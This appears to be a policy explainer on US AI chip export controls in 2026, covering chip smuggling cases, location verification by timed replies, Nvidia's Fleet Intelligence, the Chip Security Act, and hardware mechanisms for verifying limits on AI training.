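The week before, Chinese officials had warned the United States that further limits on chip exports would disrupt global supply chains. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. His remark is some evidence that Chinese companies relied on rented chips. Tencent was one of the ten companies with American approval to buy H200s, but Beijing's policy kept it from importing them freely, and now it may also lose some of the chips it could rent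 abroad.

### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument over BIS's authority by letting it control access to American technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill "by an overwhelming majority" in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule ten months later. A company that challenges the rule in court can argue that Congress considered giving BIS this power and did not do so. BIS can reply that a bill that has not become law is weak evidence of what an existing law means.

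Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed the AI OVERWATCH Act after President Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China. The bill would require the government to tell Congress before licensing direct sales of advanced chips to China and several other countries. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale, much as it can with arms exports. Mast's committee approved the bill in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress takes office, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

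## 2023 to 2026: checking where chips are and what they are used for

The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad relies on data centres' records, which a smuggler can fake. Smugglers may be able to fake the hardware too. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set out non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find after the real machines had gone to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) adds that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

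A dummy server can't answer a message, so a check that needs a reply from the chip would have exposed the trick. Location verification means using technical checks like this to find out where an exported chip is. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) noted that nobody could at the time tell where an exported chip was or who owned it.

### Timing a chip's reply

The leading method for checking where a chip is measures how long it takes to answer a message. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it and sends the result back. The server checks the signature to confirm that it was made with that key, and records the round-trip time.

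Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because cables bend, network equipment delays messages and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond of such delay adds 100 km to the limit. Radio signals travel 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious inspector who couldn't rule out a radio link would allow 1,500 km for the same reply.

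Even a loose limit on a chip's distance from a server can be enough for export controls. The nearest point of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 1,970 km from Singapore. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 13 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Hainan or mainland China, even if the signal travelled by radio at the speed of light. The method works less well near a border. It could not distinguish a chip in Hong Kong from one in neighbouring Shenzhen, and it would need a server close by to show that a chip was in northern Vietnam rather than China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km.

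Using several servers can narrow the area where the chip could be, because it must be within the distance limit for each of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes comparing each delay with past measurements and picking the most likely location. This gives a more precise answer but weaker proof, since an owner with an unusually fast private line could make a chip look closer to a server than it is. The physical limit is harder to cheat because an owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light.

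Satellite positioning would be far more precise, to within a few metres in good conditions. But IAPS warns that it is cheap to fake, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that satellite signals often can't get through data-centre walls.

### What the method needs and what it misses

Using timing to check a chip's location works only if the chip's secret key stays in the chip. If someone with physical access extracted the key, another device near the landmark server could answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. They recognised individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Timing checks also need secure landmark servers, because anyone who controls one can falsify its measurements.

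The inspector also needs a register of which chips should respond to checks and from where. A smuggled chip will probably stop responding rather than report that it is in Shenzhen, and inspectors can notice the missing response only if they know to expect one. Chips also stop responding when they break or a network fails. If 1% of three million registered chips missed a check, inspectors would have 30,000 cases to explain, most of them innocent.

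A chip can't reply until someone has installed and connected it, so the method does not cover shipping and storage, which is a serious gap. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's reinstated chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that chips often sat in boxes at data centres for weeks or months. He said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*.

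Verifying a chip's location also does not show who is using it or what it is computing. GPUs in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would pass every timing test.

### Trials and other checks

The public evidence that timing can locate a chip comes mainly from small demonstrations. Avellar and Grunewald report that a prototype they call rudimentary worked on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia privately demonstrated its own version in late 2025, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. An Nvidia official said this version estimated a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia-run servers. There seems to be no published trial on thousands of chips whose owners were trying to cheat, which would be the most important test.

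Estimates of how soon governments could rely on the method differ. Avellar and Grunewald say it would take about a year to introduce, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two to four years. An agreement between rival states would need to withstand more determined cheating than an export check, which may explain some of the difference.

The cost is small by industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The higher annual figure would buy about 360 H100s. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found timing more cost-effective than physical inspections and recommend combining it with a small number of them.

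BIS could also ask owners to hand over chips, under a proposal that Avellar and Grunewald describe. It would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. If an owner had secretly sold 5% of a large stock, a request for 60 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one that was gone (1 − 0.95^60). Data centres already replace broken GPUs, about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056, so removing a few more should not be a great burden. This method would also work for chips still in boxes, which timing checks can't cover.

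### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for managing data centres. The customer installs a program on each server that sends data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Nvidia says the data includes power use, temperature, errors, how busy the chips are and the state of their links. The program can't change a server's settings, and Nvidia has published its code so that customers can see what it collects.

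The service also checks a chip's identity and confirms that nobody has altered its firmware, the basic software built into the hardware. It does so daily or on request, using keys stored in the chip, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service can monitor H100s and H200s, which feature in many of the smuggling cases so far, but it can't confirm their identity this way.

Nvidia first required the software in South-East Asia, where cloud providers had to enrol to get official partner status, which brings better access to chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software so that they could "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia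 tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the requirement as covering only some overseas providers.

Nvidia said the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time. Huang had said a year earlier that the company had sold the equivalent of about seven million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs outside China, so coverage was probably below 1.5%. The new requirement should raise it considerably, but Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how audits would establish location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also announced no penalty for customers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Nvidia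 could presumably stop selling to them, which would be a strong threat while chips are scarce.

The program also runs on servers that the customer controls, so a dishonest neocloud can leave it off some machines. Nvidia or BIS would notice only by comparing the program's reports with sales records, which resellers make incomplete. The program does give an honest neocloud a convenient way to show that it has kept its chips.

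### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House also called for exploring location verification, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

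The text the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published that August gave the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to act. After that, no advanced chip could be exported, or transferred within a foreign country, without a security mechanism that permits location verification. On that wording, the rule would cover chips already abroad only if they changed hands or moved. Companies would also have to tell the government if they suspected diversion.

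The bill allows more methods than the debate over "tracking chips" suggests. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a version from July of that year, accepted timed replies, periodic on-site audits, or certificates from an American company that kept the chips under its own secure control. A company could therefore comply without changing its hardware. Fleet Intelligence might satisfy the law if it can establish location reliably, but the Commerce Secretary would have to decide that.

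The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Senate then put it in its version of the annual defence bill. By early November the Trump administration had commented on the defence bill's chip measures but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to keep the Act in the final version, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had yet to vote on that version, but the Act was likely to become law.

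Nvidia's position on whether the checks are possible has been unclear. Former congressional aides told the news site Semafor that in 2025 the company called the checks impossible without entirely new technology, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). By December 2025 Nvidia had demonstrated its own version. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could certainly comply, but never put it in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not confirm this. Foster is not neutral, because he is promoting the bill, but Nvidia's own software makes his account believable.

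### Chips that limit their own use

The Act would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them switch it off. Foster wants to go further with a 2027 bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to run and to check it at startup. Reuters reported that he had already proposed in 2025 that chips should not start without a valid export licence.

Other designs would cap how many chips can work together, an idea BIS had asked for advice on in 2023. Each chip could store a list of approved chips and connect at high speed only to those. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that the same function could protect a model's parameters from theft, which would give honest customers a reason to want it. But the cap would also block large clusters meant for harmless work, and it may become less effective as developers learn to train with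 much less communication between groups of chips.

The most general proposal is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A secure processor beside the accelerator, in a casing that shows or resists tampering, would check what the accelerator is doing and enforce whatever rules the parties have agreed on. The rules could be changed later without replacing the chips.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a scheme that would record training without blocking it. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory. The fingerprint, a short number computed from the parameters, would identify them without revealing them. The developer would keep a record of every large run, with its data, settings and saved copies of the model at different stages.

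An inspector then picks chips at random, reads their fingerprints and asks the developer which training run each fingerprint came from. To test the answer, the inspector repeats short stretches of the run, starting from one saved copy of the model and checking that the result matches the next. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. If the developer can't explain a fingerprint, it may have trained something in secret.

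Inspectors can detect a large training run by checking a small sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million chips, and 10,000 of them took part in a hidden run and each saved at least one fingerprint. Inspecting 300 chips at random would give a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 10,000. Inspectors must sample from all the country's chips, so Shavit's scheme also requires them to track chips from the factory. Otherwise a developer could train on chips the inspectors don't know about.

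Two technical problems remain. Repeating a stretch of training may not give exactly the same numbers, because chips can add values in a different order and round them differently. Researchers also have to show that a developer can't create a false record that passes the test.

| Mechanism | What it could do | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | show that a chip is outside a forbidden country | H100 prototype; Nvidia has demonstrated its own version |
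| Licence to run | stop a chip whose licence has lapsed | Foster plans a bill for 2027 |
| Cap on linked chips | keep small groups from forming a large cluster | proposed; likely to need redesigned chips |
| FlexHEG | enforce agreed rules on what a chip computes | research and early design |
| Shavit's fingerprints | check a developer's account of its training | research design |

Today's chips contain some of the parts these mechanisms need, such as secret keys and protected firmware, but these may be too weak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the H100 appears to have protection against reinstalling old firmware with known flaws. The paper expresses doubt that this protection is secure enough and says new chips may be necessary. The millions of accelerators already in use would not have the new features.

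### Checking a limit on training

These mechanisms would be most useful if governments agreed to limit AI development and did not trust each other to comply. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used in training, track AI chips and check what they were used for.

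Location checks would help inspectors count a country's known chips, but to enforce a cap, inspectors would also have to tell training from the ordinary use of finished models. This used to be easier because pre-training produces a distinctive pattern of traffic, as thousands of chips must regularly combine their corrections to the model. In reinforcement learning, many of the chips mostly generate answers, much as they do when serving customers. A scheme like Shavit's could still reveal that the model's parameters were changing.

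In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on nuclear facilities that countries had declared, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later began to consider more kinds of evidence about each country. Inspectors looking for undeclared AI sites could likewise examine factory output and electricity use, and interview staff. Governments that distrust the security of American chips could also attach their own monitoring devices.

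The calls to slow AI development in 2026 asked for less than this. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asks for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Evaluators with access to a company's records need no special chips. If a government refused to let foreign evaluators in, cooperation between countries would be much harder to check this way, and chip-based checks might become important.

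### The case against tracking and control

In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, set out the company's main objection, writing that building kill switches and backdoors into chips would be "a gift to hackers". He compared them to the Clipper chip, part of an American plan in the 1990s to encrypt telephone calls while letting the government listen in. Researchers found security flaws in it. Reber accepted features like those that find a lost phone, because the user controls them. In December Nvidia repeated that its GPUs had no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking.

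This is a strong argument against a licence to run, because stolen keys or a mistake by the licensing authority might stop thousands of data centres at once. The argument is much weaker against timed replies, because a chip can sign a number without giving anyone the power to turn the chip off. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that the draft Chip Security Act prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and left more intrusive measures to a later study. Any new software on a chip can have flaws, but the security risk from answering a timed request looks modest.

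Foreign buyers may not accept that distinction. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. But Beijing also wants to favour domestic chips, so it had a reason to raise the alarm whether or not it was worried. Buyers in India or the Gulf might still worry about how a future American government would use the feature, even if the code were published. For now, few of them can get comparable chips elsewhere, and they might gain if tracking made Washington willing to export more freely, as IAPS hopes.

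The effect on privacy depends on how much data the system collects. A timed reply reveals a chip's rough location and little else, but Fleet Intelligence also sends Nvidia details of how heavily customers use their GPUs. A neocloud might reasonably object to sharing that information with its supplier. A law could require the location check without requiring customers to share usage data.

The industry also argues that nobody has tested timing on a global scale. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that such a test is impossible if the industry opposes deployment until one has been done. A gradual introduction, starting with new chips in the countries where smuggling is most common, would answer both sides. The one-year deadline in the 2025 text leaves little time for that, although companies would have the option of using audits instead.

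### TPUs in Google's buildings

Most TPUs are in data centres that Google runs, so Google knows where they are without timing a signal. Two sources told Reuters in 2025 that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks where its TPUs are to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Google does not appear to have publicly described that system. It has published accounts of Titan, a security chip that checks a server's start-up software and gives the machine a cryptographic identity, which is one requirement for a location check.

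Google's own records might be enough to show that it complies with American export controls. The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act would have let an American company certify that it kept continuous, secure control of its chips abroad, an option that suits Google's foreign data centres well. Google also controls the software that schedules work on TPUs, so it could probably report large training runs without changing the chips. A Chinese inspector checking a limit on training would have much less reason to trust Google's records and would want evidence that Google could not edit.

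Google may not run the buildings that house the TPU racks Broadcom sells to Anthropic and perhaps others. The Act would probably require some kind of location check for racks sent abroad, and the company providing it would have far less experience than Nvidia now has of tracking chips outside its own sites.
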